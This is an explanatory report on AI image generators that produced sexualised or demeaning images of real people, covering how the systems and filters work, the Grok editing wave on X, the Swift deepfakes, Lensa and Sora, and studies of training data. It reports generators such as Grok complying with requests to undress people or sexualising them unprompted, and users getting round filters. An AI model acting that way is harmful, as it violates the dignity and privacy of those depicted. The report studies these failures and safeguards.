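# Errors of judgement in AI image generators: sexualised images of real people, their causes and the safeguards

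## How image generators work and what counts as an error of judgement

An image generator is an AI system that makes or alters pictures or video from a written request, a supplied picture, or both. General-purpose generators will draw almost any subject, and people make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). Several of these generators have also produced sexualised pictures of real people, meaning individuals a viewer can recognise, whether or not they are famous. In August 2025 a reporter asked Grok Imagine, the picture and video tool of Elon Musk's company xAI, for Taylor Swift celebrating at a music festival, chose the tool's "spicy" setting, and got a video of Swift tearing off her clothes and dancing topless. The request did not mention undressing, according to The Verge's *Grok’s ‘spicy’ video setting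 instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025).

### From request to picture

Many current generators make a picture by starting with random noise and cleaning it up. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a design with three parts. A language model that can also read pictures turns the request into numbers that represent its meaning. A second network, the autoencoder, compresses pictures into a much smaller grid of numbers and can expand that grid back into a full picture. A third network, the diffusion transformer, generates the picture on the small grid, guided by the numbers from the request.

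The drawing proceeds in steps. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) gives the rule for flow matching, a common version of the method. In words it is:

next picture = current picture + length of step × v(current picture, time, request)

Here v is the trained network's output, a direction of change that points from the noisy picture towards the average of all the clean pictures that could be under the noise, given the request. In the early steps, many clean pictures fit, so their average is a blur. Fewer fit with each step, and after the last step the noise is gone.

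Developers train the network on captioned pictures. They add noise to a picture and adjust the network until it can remove the noise with the caption's help. The Qwen team started with pictures 256 pixels on a side and worked up to 2,048. When a request leaves out details, such as the clothes and pose of a singer at a festival, the network fills them in with whatever tended to accompany similar words in training.

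Some newer systems are autoregressive, meaning they produce a picture piece by piece, basing each piece on the request and the pieces before it, much as a chatbot produces text. OpenAI (2025) described the image generation in GPT-4o this way and its older DALL·E as a diffusion model. In GPT-4o, the same model holds the conversation and generates the images.

Language models can also change or plan a request before the image is drawn. Qwen-Image-2.0 has a "prompt enhancer" that rewrites requests. In the "thinking mode" described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), a reasoning model can search the web and plan the picture first. The drawing stage may therefore receive something quite different from what the user typed, for better or worse. OpenAI tested both modes on requests written to break its rules. Before any filtering, 22.0% of the images made in the ordinary mode violated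 policy, against 6.7% in thinking mode. OpenAI attributes the drop to training the thinking model to turn such requests into safe ones. The results suggest that the planning stage matters a lot, but OpenAI wrote the requests itself and they covered violence and other subjects as well as sex, so the figures don't measure how often either mode produces sexualised images.

### Presets and filters

The product built around the model can also include presets, which are styles or modes that it adds to the request when the user selects them. Grok Imagine offered four for video, and The Star's *Elon Musk's AI made fake Taylor Swift nudes* (2025) describes the "spicy" one as a built-in tool for adding provocative elements. The full instruction combines the user's words, the preset and any rewriting by a language model, and the user may see only their own words.

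Filters sit on either side of the drawing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* sets out an order that, with presets and planning added, gives the following outline:

1. The user writes a request and may add a photograph or choose a preset.
2. A request filter checks the words, the supplied pictures and ideally the earlier conversation. In OpenAI's system a language model looks at the request first, and a second model then examines words and pictures together, since an ordinary photograph and an ordinary sentence can add up to a malicious edit.
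3. A language model may plan the picture or rewrite the request.
4. The image model draws.
5. An output classifier, a model that examines the finished picture, decides whether the user may see it.

Real products vary the order of these steps, which affects what their filters can catch. A filter that checks only the typed words cannot catch what a preset adds afterwards. When The Verge's reporter explicitly asked Grok Imagine for nude pictures, it returned blank squares, so some check was working, but that check did not stop the festival video. An outside test cannot establish how xAI had arranged its checks, but the result fits a system that screened still pictures and let finished clips through.

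### Drawing from text, editing a photograph, animating a still

How a person's likeness gets into the picture strongly affects who is at risk. When a generator works from text alone, the likeness has to come from training. A model learns a face well only if its training data included many captioned pictures of that face, which in practice mostly limits it to famous people.

Editing removes this limit because the user supplies a photograph that already contains the person's likeness, then says what to change. The Qwen team trained one model to both generate and edit images, with examples that included altering a subject's attributes, replacing backgrounds and merging several pictures into one. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) announced a model that could also transform images supplied to it, and Images 2.5 is better still at preserving the subject of a photograph over several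 rounds of changes. This is useful for retouching a family portrait, but it also means that a single photograph from a social media page is enough to make a convincing fake of someone who isn't famous.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied 50,041 public conversations on the social network X in which Grok, xAI's chatbot, had produced an image. Among the people sexualised in the cases they confirmed, 22.7% were private individuals. That share is rough, because the model used to sort people into categories such as celebrities, politicians and private individuals was right only 52% of the time when the researchers checked it. They think the share is more likely too low than too high.

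Animation starts from a still, either generated or supplied, and the model generates the frames that follow. Its output determines how the person moves and what the movement uncovers, often with no written instruction beyond a preset. An unobjectionable still can therefore become a clip that almost everyone would object to. The *Sora 2* system card, for OpenAI's 2025 video generator, reports that OpenAI at first took the blunt precaution of restricting uploads of pictures that showed a photorealistic person.

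### What counts as an error of judgement

In this report, an error of judgement is an output that a socially competent person doing the same job would have known not to make. An illustrator commissioned to draw a singer at a festival would not hand in a topless portrait, and a photo retoucher would refuse a stranger's request to undress a colleague. Neither would need a written rule to decide this. The term describes the output and implies nothing about whether a machine has judgement. It excludes failures of skill, such as garbled lettering or a missing object. The festival video, for example, was an error of judgement even though it was fairly successful technically.

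Competent people disagree about borderline cases. Three members of Fontana's team separately judged whether Grok had complied with requests for intimate imagery in the same 200 conversations. Their agreement was substantial but well short of unanimous, at 0.736 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They differed over whether a picture was intimate, and sometimes over whether it showed a real person. The definition therefore works for clear cases, but somebody has to decide in advance how to classify the rest.

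Errors of this kind take three forms. A generator may sexualise someone without being asked. It may comply with a request it should refuse. It may also produce a sexualised image through a series of small edits that each look harmless.

The festival video is the best-known example of a generator sexualising someone without being asked, but not the clearest, because a user who picks the "spicy" preset has asked for something. The stills that came before it are in one way better evidence, because the festival request produced them without a preset. There were more than 30, and several already showed Swift in revealing clothes, though some of these may not be errors, since people do wear revealing clothes to festivals. The request's wording was innocent, so a request filter had nothing to detect, and any remedy had to be in the model, the preset or a check on the finished picture.

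Compliance with bad requests is easier to count. Fontana and colleagues confirmed 1,526 conversations, 3.05% of their sample, in which a user explicitly asked for sexualised imagery of a person and Grok supplied it. In 1,469 of them, the user referred to the person as someone other than themselves, which makes consent unlikely, though the researchers couldn't verify it. The sample contains only conversations in which Grok produced an image, so it leaves out requests that Grok refused outright. The 3.05% therefore doesn't measure how often Grok complied with requests it should have refused.

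The same conversations show how a sexualised picture can result from modest changes. Users asked for alterations to clothing, pose, fabric or setting, and three quarters of the confirmed cases combined at least two kinds of change. Many such changes, the researchers write, "may look innocuous in isolation". They counted which kinds of change occurred together but not the order, so the count is stronger evidence that users combined changes than that they escalated gradually. In either case, a check that looks at one instruction at a time is poorly suited to catching the problem. A human retoucher would notice by the third instruction where the job was heading, because they would remember the first two and could see the photograph.

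These forms overlap. A string of small edits often includes at least one request that the system should have refused even in isolation. The distinction is still useful when choosing safeguards, because a filter that catches every explicit request won't stop the system from generating a striptease that the user didn't ask for.

### Sexualised images and intimate images

A sexualised image presents someone sexually through clothing, pose, exposure or setting, whether or not it shows nudity. Intimate images are a narrower class, covered by most laws, that show intimate body parts or sexual activity. The topless video of Swift was both sexualised and intimate. Other clips from the same test, in which she swayed or gestured suggestively at her clothes, were sexualised but not intimate. A photograph of a swimmer at a race is neither, even though it shows a lot of skin.

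Much of the abuse falls in the gap between the two. Only 42.2% of the confirmed Grok conversations involved a request to remove clothing or otherwise increase nudity, while 54.1% involved a change into a sexualised outfit, though a conversation could count under both. A company that relies on a nudity detector may therefore stay close to the legal category but miss much of the abuse. Terminology makes the gap harder to see. Non-consensual intimate imagery, or NCII, means intimate images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent, but researchers often use the term or a close variant to cover sexualised images too, as Fontana and colleagues do.

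### Why a fake picture still does harm

A fabricated picture can harm the person it shows even though the event never happened. The closest evidence on how victims experience such images comes from *‘It’s Torture for the Soul’*, for which McGlynn, Johnson and colleagues (2020) interviewed 75 people in the UK, Australia and New Zealand whose nude or sexual images someone had made, shared or threatened to share without consent. They identified five connected harms. Many interviewees described a rupture that split their lives into before and after. Others described harm that never stopped, because the images could always resurface, and the dread of waiting for that to happen. People withdrew from friends, family and the internet, and many women felt unsafe in public and restricted what they did. One woman dyed her hair and deliberately put on weight to avoid being recognised.

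The researchers found that the form of the abuse did not determine how severe the harm was. This finding should be applied to AI images with some care, because only "a very small number" of the 75 had suffered digital alteration of their pictures, and the interviews date from 2017 and 2018, before today's image generators existed. Some of the harm they described, such as betrayal by a partner they had trusted with a real photograph, has no exact equivalent when a stranger edits a holiday photo. But most of the harms arise because other people see the picture and recognise the person, which also happens with a convincing fake. In *Grok's "Spicy" AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*, the American anti-sexual-violence organisation RAINN quotes a survivor who described how a man turned her Instagram photographs into AI fakes and posted them on several pornography sites with her face and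 name.

McGlynn and colleagues also distinguish the wrong from the harm. Making a sexual image of someone without consent breaches that person's dignity, privacy and sexual autonomy, even if no further damage follows. Labelling the picture as AI-generated can correct a false belief about what the person did, but the person still hasn't consented and viewers still look at the image.

### Where an error can be prevented

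There are six points at which someone can stop such a picture or limit the damage:

- Law and rule: legislators set the minimum, and the company writes down which pictures of real people its system must not make. Filters and tests need that rule to work from.
- The model: developers can keep sexual material out of the training data, or change a trained model so that it can no longer draw a given thing or person well.
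- The request: a filter can examine the typed words together with the preset, any supplied photograph and the earlier turns of the conversation.
- The picture: an output classifier can examine what the model has actually drawn, including every part of a video.
- The test: before release, testers can try abusive requests and also perfectly ordinary ones, like the request for a singer at a festival.
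- The response: when a picture gets out anyway, the company can take it down, act on the report and stop the same user from making another.

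## Cases in which image generators sexualised or demeaned real people

### Taylor Swift in 2024 and 2025

In January 2024, sexually explicit AI images of Taylor Swift spread across X, and one post drew more than 47 million views before X suspended the account behind it. Reporters traced the images to a Telegram group whose members used Designer, a free image generator from Microsoft. Microsoft's rules banned sexual images made without consent, and Designer had filters against such requests, but the group's members deliberately worked around the filters. Microsoft then changed Designer to make this misuse harder to repeat, and X blocked searches for Swift's name for a few days.

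An ordinary request and the "spicy" preset were enough to produce the festival video of August 2025, which showed Swift topless. xAI's acceptable use policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, and its tool blocked direct requests for nudity, but neither safeguard stopped the clip. The request named Swift, so the tool did not need face recognition to identify her as a real person.

xAI kept the mode. Musk has defended it on the ground that Grok should allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, as R-rated films do, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. In May 2026 Musk's rocket company SpaceX, by then the owner of xAI, warned prospective investors that Grok's more permissive modes carried a heightened risk of "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery".

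### How the editing wave on X began

The largest episode so far began on X in the last days of 2025. Grok has a public account there. A user replies to somebody's post, tags the account and asks for a change to the photograph, and Grok publicly posts the altered picture in the same thread. A single reply thus replaced several steps. Fontana and colleagues point out that before such a service existed, an abuser had to find a capable tool, obtain a photograph, generate the fake in private and then publish it somewhere else.

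People had been asking Grok to undress women since at least May 2025. In late December, X added a button for editing any posted image with one click, and use rose sharply. *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online hate and disinformation, dates the surge to 29 December, shortly after Musk announced the button. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), by the New York Times reporters Conger, Freedman and Thompson, dates it to 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. The reporters counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before that post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with it, a fourteenfold rise.

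Users asked Grok to undress women, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual positions. The targets included influencers, musicians, actresses and, according to Conger and colleagues, people who appeared to be everyday users. One target, Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, told Fortune that users were turning pictures from her X profile into explicit fakes.

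Most requests concerned someone else's post. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the Paris non-profit AI Forensics, analysed 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. At least a quarter of them asked for an image. Of all the mentions, 95.3% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were to a post written by someone other than the person tagging Grok. This makes it very unlikely that users were mostly playing with their own photographs, but it doesn't establish that the person in each photograph objected, since people also post pictures of actors and friends.

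*AI-generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) reports that X's published risk assessment listed as safeguards automatic detection of content that broke its rules and a system that compares pictures with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. That system cannot catch a picture that Grok has only just made, because nobody has had the chance to report it. AI Forensics also found that users did not have to circumvent anything, because simple, direct requests worked.

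The first public response came from the Grok chatbot's account, which posted, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them," as Fatimah reported on 3 January in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (2026). A language model writes that account's posts, so the statement is poor evidence of what anyone at xAI was doing. On the same day, Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, but his warning did not change the generator.

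Grok continued to produce the images. Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes, followed its account for 24 hours in early January and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour, 85% of everything it made. In *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, Nolan (2026) compares this with an average of 79 an hour for the five other leading websites for such images.

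### What X restricted and what stayed open

On 9 January (8 January according to Conger and colleagues), Grok began telling users on X that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. In theory, X could identify paying users more easily because it held their card details. Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, told Nolan that users could avoid identification with false details and temporary payment methods, and that identifying an offender afterwards does not restrict the model itself. St. Clair said that many of the accounts targeting her already had verified status, which X gives to paying users.

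Verified users accounted for 22% of the images in AI Forensics' data before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had carried on as before, the limit would have removed nearly four fifths of the images and left the proportion of sexualised ones roughly the same. The limit reduced the number of images, probably by a lot, but paying users could still ask for the same things.

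People who didn't pay could still make or edit images in other ways. Tech Brew (2026) cited The Verge's finding that a free user could still select a picture on X and click "Edit image", on a computer or a phone. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported on the day of the change that the separate Grok app was also still making pictures for non-subscribers.

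X announced a second round of restrictions on 14 January. The first was a technical block, applied to all users including subscribers, to stop the Grok account from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The second stopped users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, but only in countries where such pictures are illegal. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes both. Gizmodo found the post confusing because the rules differed depending on whether someone tagged the Grok account or used the Grok tab inside X. The announcement concerned X, and PBS reported that same week that the standalone app was still generating explicit images.

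On the public account, about half of Grok's images in Bouchaud's sample from the last week of December showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis. AI Forensics found that the figure had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January. X announced its block on the evening of the 14th, so most of the fall came before the announcement. Either X had switched on filters without saying so, or the paid limit had driven away the users who made most of these requests, or both. The figures can't show which.

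The block was also narrow. In the following days, Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok, the chatbot behind the public account. They uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, inventing scenarios in which the person pictured had not consented. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced such images in 45 of 55 attempts, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had said that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that the images would be used to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, Grok complied in 29 of 43 attempts. With so few attempts, the drop from 82% to 67% could easily be chance,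 and xAI didn't answer questions about what it had changed.

When Grok did not produce the requested image, it sometimes gave no reply or a generic error, or drew a different person who appeared to be invented. It described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama received the same or nearly the same requests and declined every one. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or sex acts, so most of the pictures Grok produced would fall outside the usual legal definition of an intimate image. Producing them was still a very clear error of judgement, because the user had told the system plainly that the person did not consent.

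By 19 March xAI had also limited image generation on the Grok website and app to paying subscribers.

### Why the counts of sexualised Grok images differ

Several groups measured the wave of sexualised images, and their percentages range from 3% to 85%. All the figures below concern images that Grok posted publicly on X.

| Who counted | Dates | What they examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
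| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Random 20,000 of 4.6 million images | Photorealistic people in sexual poses or situations, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids | 65%, about 3 million images |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 of 4.4 million images | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million images |
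| Oh, in Nolan | 24 hours in early January | Images posted in that time | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | 85%, about 6,700 an hour |
| AI Forensics | 13 to 14 January | A later set of images | People in minimal attire | Below 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 conversations with an image | Explicit requests for sexualised images of real people that Grok met | 2.94% to 3.05% |

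Sampling error explains almost none of the difference between these figures. In a random sample of 20,000, it would change the 65% by less than one percentage point. The figures differ because people counted different things at different times.

Of the two large estimates from early January, the one by Conger and colleagues in the Times counted only women, while the one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted everybody. Bouchaud found that 81% of the people in minimal attire a week earlier were women. If the same held for the Center's images, its 65% would fall to about 53% for women alone, still well above the Times's 41%. The remaining gap probably comes from the definitions. The Center counted any photorealistic person in swimwear, so it would always include a woman standing on a beach in a bikini. The Times might not, because it used one model to find images containing women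 and another to judge whether each image was sexual. It checked some by hand and described the result as conservative.

Neither estimate measures consent. The Center says it did not examine the requests or the original photographs, so its figure of 3 million includes pictures that were already sexualised before Grok edited them, pictures that people requested of themselves, and images that Grok generated from scratch. Its classifier sorted pictures well by the Center's own broad definition, with an F1 score of 95%. This score combines the share of flagged pictures that were flagged correctly with the share of sexualised pictures that the classifier found.

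Oh's count is also odd because it has the highest percentage but not the highest volume. If 6,700 an hour was 85% of Grok's output, Grok was making about 7,900 images an hour, whereas the Times's total works out at roughly 20,000 an hour. Perhaps that day was quieter, or her collection missed some posts. Her comparison with other websites would still hold in either case, because the gap there is so large.

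The two figures from AI Forensics are the best evidence that the public account changed, because they are the only ones measured the same way before and after X's restrictions. They do not cover pictures made in private on the website or app.

The 3% in the last row and the Center's 65% are based on different criteria, so they do not show a decline. The Center would count a picture of someone in swimwear even if nobody had asked for it to be sexualised, but Fontana and colleagues would not. Fontana and colleagues also had no data from before January, and they say they cannot tell whether the abuse rose or fell.

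Their sample hints at a fall in the volume of images. Grok produced an image in 51,477 of the 2,039,067 conversations they collected, about 2.5%, whereas at least a quarter of the mentions in Bouchaud's December sample were requests for one. The comparison is rough because one figure counts images delivered and the other counts requests, but one would expect a tenfold gap after X began limiting image generation to paying users.

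### Explicit requests that Grok still met

X said in January that the Grok account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing. Fontana and colleagues collected all their conversations from that account weeks later, so each of their 1,526 confirmed cases is a picture that either got past the restrictions or fell outside them.

The researchers had asked X for official access to data in late 2025, but X declined, so they set up ten accounts that opened Grok's public replies page at random times each day and saved the latest conversations, usually about twenty at a time. This gave them roughly a random sample of Grok's public replies. They kept the conversations in which Grok had generated an image, except for 1,436 whose images were no longer available. Users may have deleted some of these images, and X may have removed others. If X removed sexualised images more often than ordinary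 ones, the true rate was somewhat higher than the reported one.

The team then used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model that processes both text and images, to classify the remaining 50,041 conversations by whether the user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and whether Grok complied. It flagged 2,643 as meeting both criteria. A single researcher reviewed all of these to arrive at the 1,526, because the team wanted to limit how many people saw the material. Excluding the 57 conversations in which users presented themselves as the person pictured lowers the rate from 3.05% to 2.94%.

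The cases occurred throughout the five weeks. They made up a low single-digit percentage of image conversations on most days, more than 4% on several days, and slightly more than 6% on one day. They came from 839 users, and more than half came from a minority who made repeated requests.

The researchers used a language model to group summaries of the 1,526 conversations by the recurring kinds of change people had asked for. A conversation can belong to more than one group.

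| Kind of change | Share of confirmed conversations |
|---|---|
| More revealing clothing or more skin | 60.4% |
| A sexualised outfit | 54.1% |
| Removing clothes or increasing nudity | 42.2% |
| Swapping in a particular costume | 28.4% |
| Adding visual effects, props or other people | 25.5% |
| A different pose or camera angle | 20.2% |
| A different or more transparent material | 14.7% |
| Enlarging a part of the body | 10.3% |
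| Altering the cut of a garment | 9.9% |
| Replacing clothes with swimwear | 5.2% |
| Altering the face | 5.1% |

Swimwear ranks almost last. In December, "bikini" had been one of the most common words in the requests that Bouchaud collected, and it was the garment that X's announcement named. The simplest explanation is that the block worked against bikinis and users asked for other things instead, as the leotards of mid-January had already suggested. The fashion may also have passed, or paying subscribers may have wanted different pictures from earlier users. Without a matching sample from December, it is impossible to choose between these explanations.

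Some types of change also tended to be requested together. One group consisted of more revealing clothes, less clothing, swimwear and altered garments. Changes of costume, material and effects formed a second group, and changes to the body and face a third. Changes of pose were not strongly associated with any other type. Costume swaps often involved two pictures, one of the target and one of the outfit.

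Most of these conversations (85.9%) targeted one person, and 11.6% targeted two. Of all the targets, 80.9% appeared feminine and 19.1% masculine. The gender split is the most reliable finding about who the targets were, because Qwen3.5's labels for apparent gender matched those of human reviewers 99.5% of the time.

The split by public role is much less reliable, since Qwen3.5 got the role right only about half the time. It labelled 25.1% of the targets content creators, 23.9% celebrities, 22.7% private individuals, 6.2% adult content creators and 5.3% politicians, with 16.7% in other roles. Human reviewers also struggled, because a photograph and a short profile often don't reveal whether somebody makes a living from posting pictures. The abuse does not seem to have been concentrated on a few stars, since the two most common names appeared in just 28 conversations each. Musk was also among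 the most frequent targets.

Bouchaud had found recognisable public figures in only 6% of Grok's December images and concluded that most of the rest probably showed regular users or minor influencers. In the later sample, celebrities alone make up nearly a quarter of the targets. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 6% is a share of all Grok's images, sexualised or not, and counts only faces that Google's Gemini model could name. The later sample consists entirely of sexualised people and comes from a time when Grok's public account served almost only paying users. Both counts suggest that many targets were not famous.

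### Later findings, June to November 2026

In June 2026 WIRED looked through hundreds of public links on Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of celebrities and a politician, some of them photorealistic. IBTimes UK reports that some of the material had appeared on X only days earlier. The website hid the dates of most pictures, so many could have been made before the January restrictions. Even so, the company was still hosting such images, and at least a few were recent. The links can't be used to estimate how often Grok produces such material, because creations on the site are private unless the user shares them.

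xAI had publicly committed itself by then. After an NBC report in April, X's safety team declared that it prohibited users from making explicit fakes without consent and from undressing real people with its tools. When WIRED asked about the June material, neither xAI nor X replied, but the pictures disappeared from the website and X took down the posts that linked to them.

WIRED also reported some evidence in xAI's favour. Researchers said that filters added since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and users of deepfake forums were complaining about tighter moderation, which suggests the filters were having some effect. But Canada's privacy commissioner found the same month that xAI had not demonstrated that its safeguards worked.

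WIRED tried similar requests on Grok's rivals. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude blocked them. Gemini rejected one and fulfilled another, producing a picture of a celebrity held in a giant's hand. In January, Gemini had declined all of Reuters' requests. The two tests used different requests, so the results don't show that Gemini had got worse, but one round of refusals is not enough to call a system safe.

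*X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) covers the newest development, a pair of lawsuits that Oregon and Virginia brought against SpaceX in November 2026. The company answered that offenders had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that it had promptly tightened protections designed to refuse explicit images of minors or real people. That statement concerned Grok Imagine and material showing minors. It would not accurately describe the public replies of late December, which plain requests were enough to produce. "Explicit" is also narrower than "sexualised", so a system could refuse every explicit image of a real person and still produce most of what the Reuters reporters obtained.

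### Cases that were not sexual

Image generators have also demeaned people without sexualising them, and the same difference between model errors and deliberate misuse appears there.

In July 2023 Rona Wang, an Asian American graduate of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uploaded a photograph of herself to the generator Playground AI and asked for a professional profile picture. The generator returned a portrait with lighter skin and blue eyes. Wang had asked for neither change, so this was an error by the model. A human retoucher would have understood why the changes were insulting. The company's founder replied that the model couldn't follow such instructions and had produced something generic, and said he hoped to fix it.

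OpenAI launched its Sora video app at the end of September 2025 with a rule that protected living people who had not agreed to appear but allowed depictions of historical figures. Under this rule, users were able to make crude and racist videos that deliberately insulted Martin Luther King Jr. OpenAI's restriction on uploading photographs of people could not prevent this, because the model could already reproduce King's face and voice from its training. On 16 October, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the app would stop depicting him while the company strengthened its protections for historical figures. OpenAI also said that the representatives of other dead public figures could ask for the same.

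The Grok wave also included such demeaning edits. In one thread that Bouchaud examined, a woman had posted her own picture, and users asked Grok to put her in a Nazi SS uniform and to make sexualised versions. Grok did both. This too was deliberate misuse, made easy by the lack of any effective filter. AI Forensics gives another example that a nudity detector would miss, the removal of a Muslim woman's hijab. The edited picture may show only a woman's hair, and seeing what is wrong with it requires knowing what the headscarf means to her.

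## How training leads image models to sexualise people

The clearest case of a generator sexualising someone unprompted predates Grok's picture tools. In late 2022 Lensa, a photo-retouching app from Prisma Labs, added a feature that turned selfies into fantasy and comic-book portraits. Users uploaded 10 to 20 photographs and chose a gender, according to *Avatars Gone Wild*. Melissa Heikkilä, a reporter at MIT Technology Review, tried it and counted 16 topless images among her 100 avatars, plus another 14 that showed her in very skimpy clothes and sexualised poses.

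Heikkilä, who has Asian heritage, and a colleague with Chinese heritage got similar results, while a white female colleague got far fewer sexualised pictures. When Heikkilä used the male setting, she got pictures of herself clothed and in neutral poses, several in a white coat, but also some female nudes. Three people are a tiny sample, but Popular Science's *The good and the bad of Lensa’s AI portraits* reports that complaints were common enough for Prisma Labs to address female users' results in its FAQ.

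Lensa ran on Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator from Stability AI. The app wrote the prompts for its users. In a follow-up for MIT Technology Review (2022), Heikkilä suggested that the male setting probably used different prompts, so Lensa's wording may have called for some of the revealing costumes. Stability AI pointed out that Stable Diffusion came with a safety filter, which Lensa apparently hadn't used. That would explain why the pictures reached Heikkilä, but not why the model generated them.

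### What the training pictures contain

Stability AI trained the early versions of Stable Diffusion on parts of LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.85 billion captioned pictures from the web. Most audits have examined a smaller predecessor, LAION-400M, whose captions are alt text, the descriptions that web pages include for blind readers and for when a picture fails to load.

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, first tested the collection's public search page. Ordinary words such as "Asian", "Indian" and "aunty" returned pornography, and some results were doctored pictures of female celebrities. To check whether the search software was the cause, they searched the text of all 413,871,335 entries for three words and counted how many matching entries also had a term from a short sexual word list in the caption or web address.

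| Word in the caption | Matching entries | Share with a listed sexual term |
|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 34.1% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28.2% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16.4% |

These percentages are rough. The word list included "hot", which a simple text search also finds inside "photo" and "hotel". The collection's own automatic label marked only 164 of the 11,782 suspect "Desi" entries as unsafe. Birhane and colleagues took this as a sign that the label was unreliable, but it could also mean that their word list caught many innocent pictures. They also tested no equivalent words for men. The audit establishes that the collection contained pornography and that some of it was attached to everyday words for women, but it is much weaker evidence of how much there was.

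Repetition in the training data probably made the problem worse. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) found that nearly 30% of the entries in LAION-2B-en, a later English-language collection, are duplicates. Heikkilä reports that Stable Diffusion 2.0's developers removed often-repeated images because a model's associations grow stronger with each repetition.

More recent work connects the training data to what models generate. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used automatic classifiers to label nearly 200 million people in the collection. About 42% appeared to be men and 35% women, so the problem is how the pictures show women and which words accompany those pictures, rather than an excess of women.

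The team then took 3,710 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and had two early versions of Stable Diffusion draw 100 pictures for each. For every word, they compared the share of women in the generated pictures with the share in the training pictures captioned with that word. A straight line relating the two shares accounted for 63% to 64% of the variation between words. This is a strong link, but the models had trained on parts of LAION-5B, which Girrbach and colleagues assumed was similar to the collection they had labelled. They also measured only how often the models drew women, not what the women wore, though it would be surprising if clothing worked very differently.

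Some of the skew in generated images comes from the web. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that online media represent women as younger than men across occupations, although US census data show no systematic age gap between women and men in the workforce. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in four open image generators, using prompts for 20 occupations that did not mention age. The women looked younger than the men in 79 of the 80 combinations of model and occupation, by 1.8 to 9.1 years on average.

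### From captions to associations

Stable Diffusion processes requests with part of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns a picture into one list of numbers and a caption into another. Training makes the two lists more similar when the picture and caption belong together, and less similar when they don't. The makers of LAION-400M also used CLIP to choose their data, discarding any picture whose caption matched it poorly. CLIP's associations could therefore affect both which pictures a generator is trained on and how it interprets requests.

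Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, tested nine versions of CLIP. For each of three fields (science, medicine and business) they collected 20 photographs of women and 20 of men at work, leaving out anything sexually suggestive. They measured how much closer each photograph was to phrases describing someone as a sexual partner than to job titles such as "surgeon". Then they calculated an effect size, d:

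d = (average for women − average for men) ÷ standard deviation across all the photographs

By convention, an effect size (d) of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. In business, the women's photographs were significantly closer to the sexual phrases in eight of the nine models, with d as high as 1.20. The same was true of seven models in medicine but only three in science, where two models showed a very slight difference in the opposite direction. Since the photographs were not suggestive, the difference must come from what CLIP had learned about pictures of women.

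In another test, Wolfe and colleagues used photographs of ten women, each shown both fully dressed and in a bra. A captioning program built on CLIP used words for the women's emotions less than half as often when they were partly undressed.

The team also used Stable Diffusion itself to generate pictures of 18-year-olds, 100 of each sex. An automatic detector classed 42% of the female pictures as sexualised, but never more than 9% of the male ones. The prompts used the words "girl" and "boy", which may have affected the result. Two researchers checked the detector on pictures from another generator and judged more of them sexualised than it had, so its figures are probably not too high.

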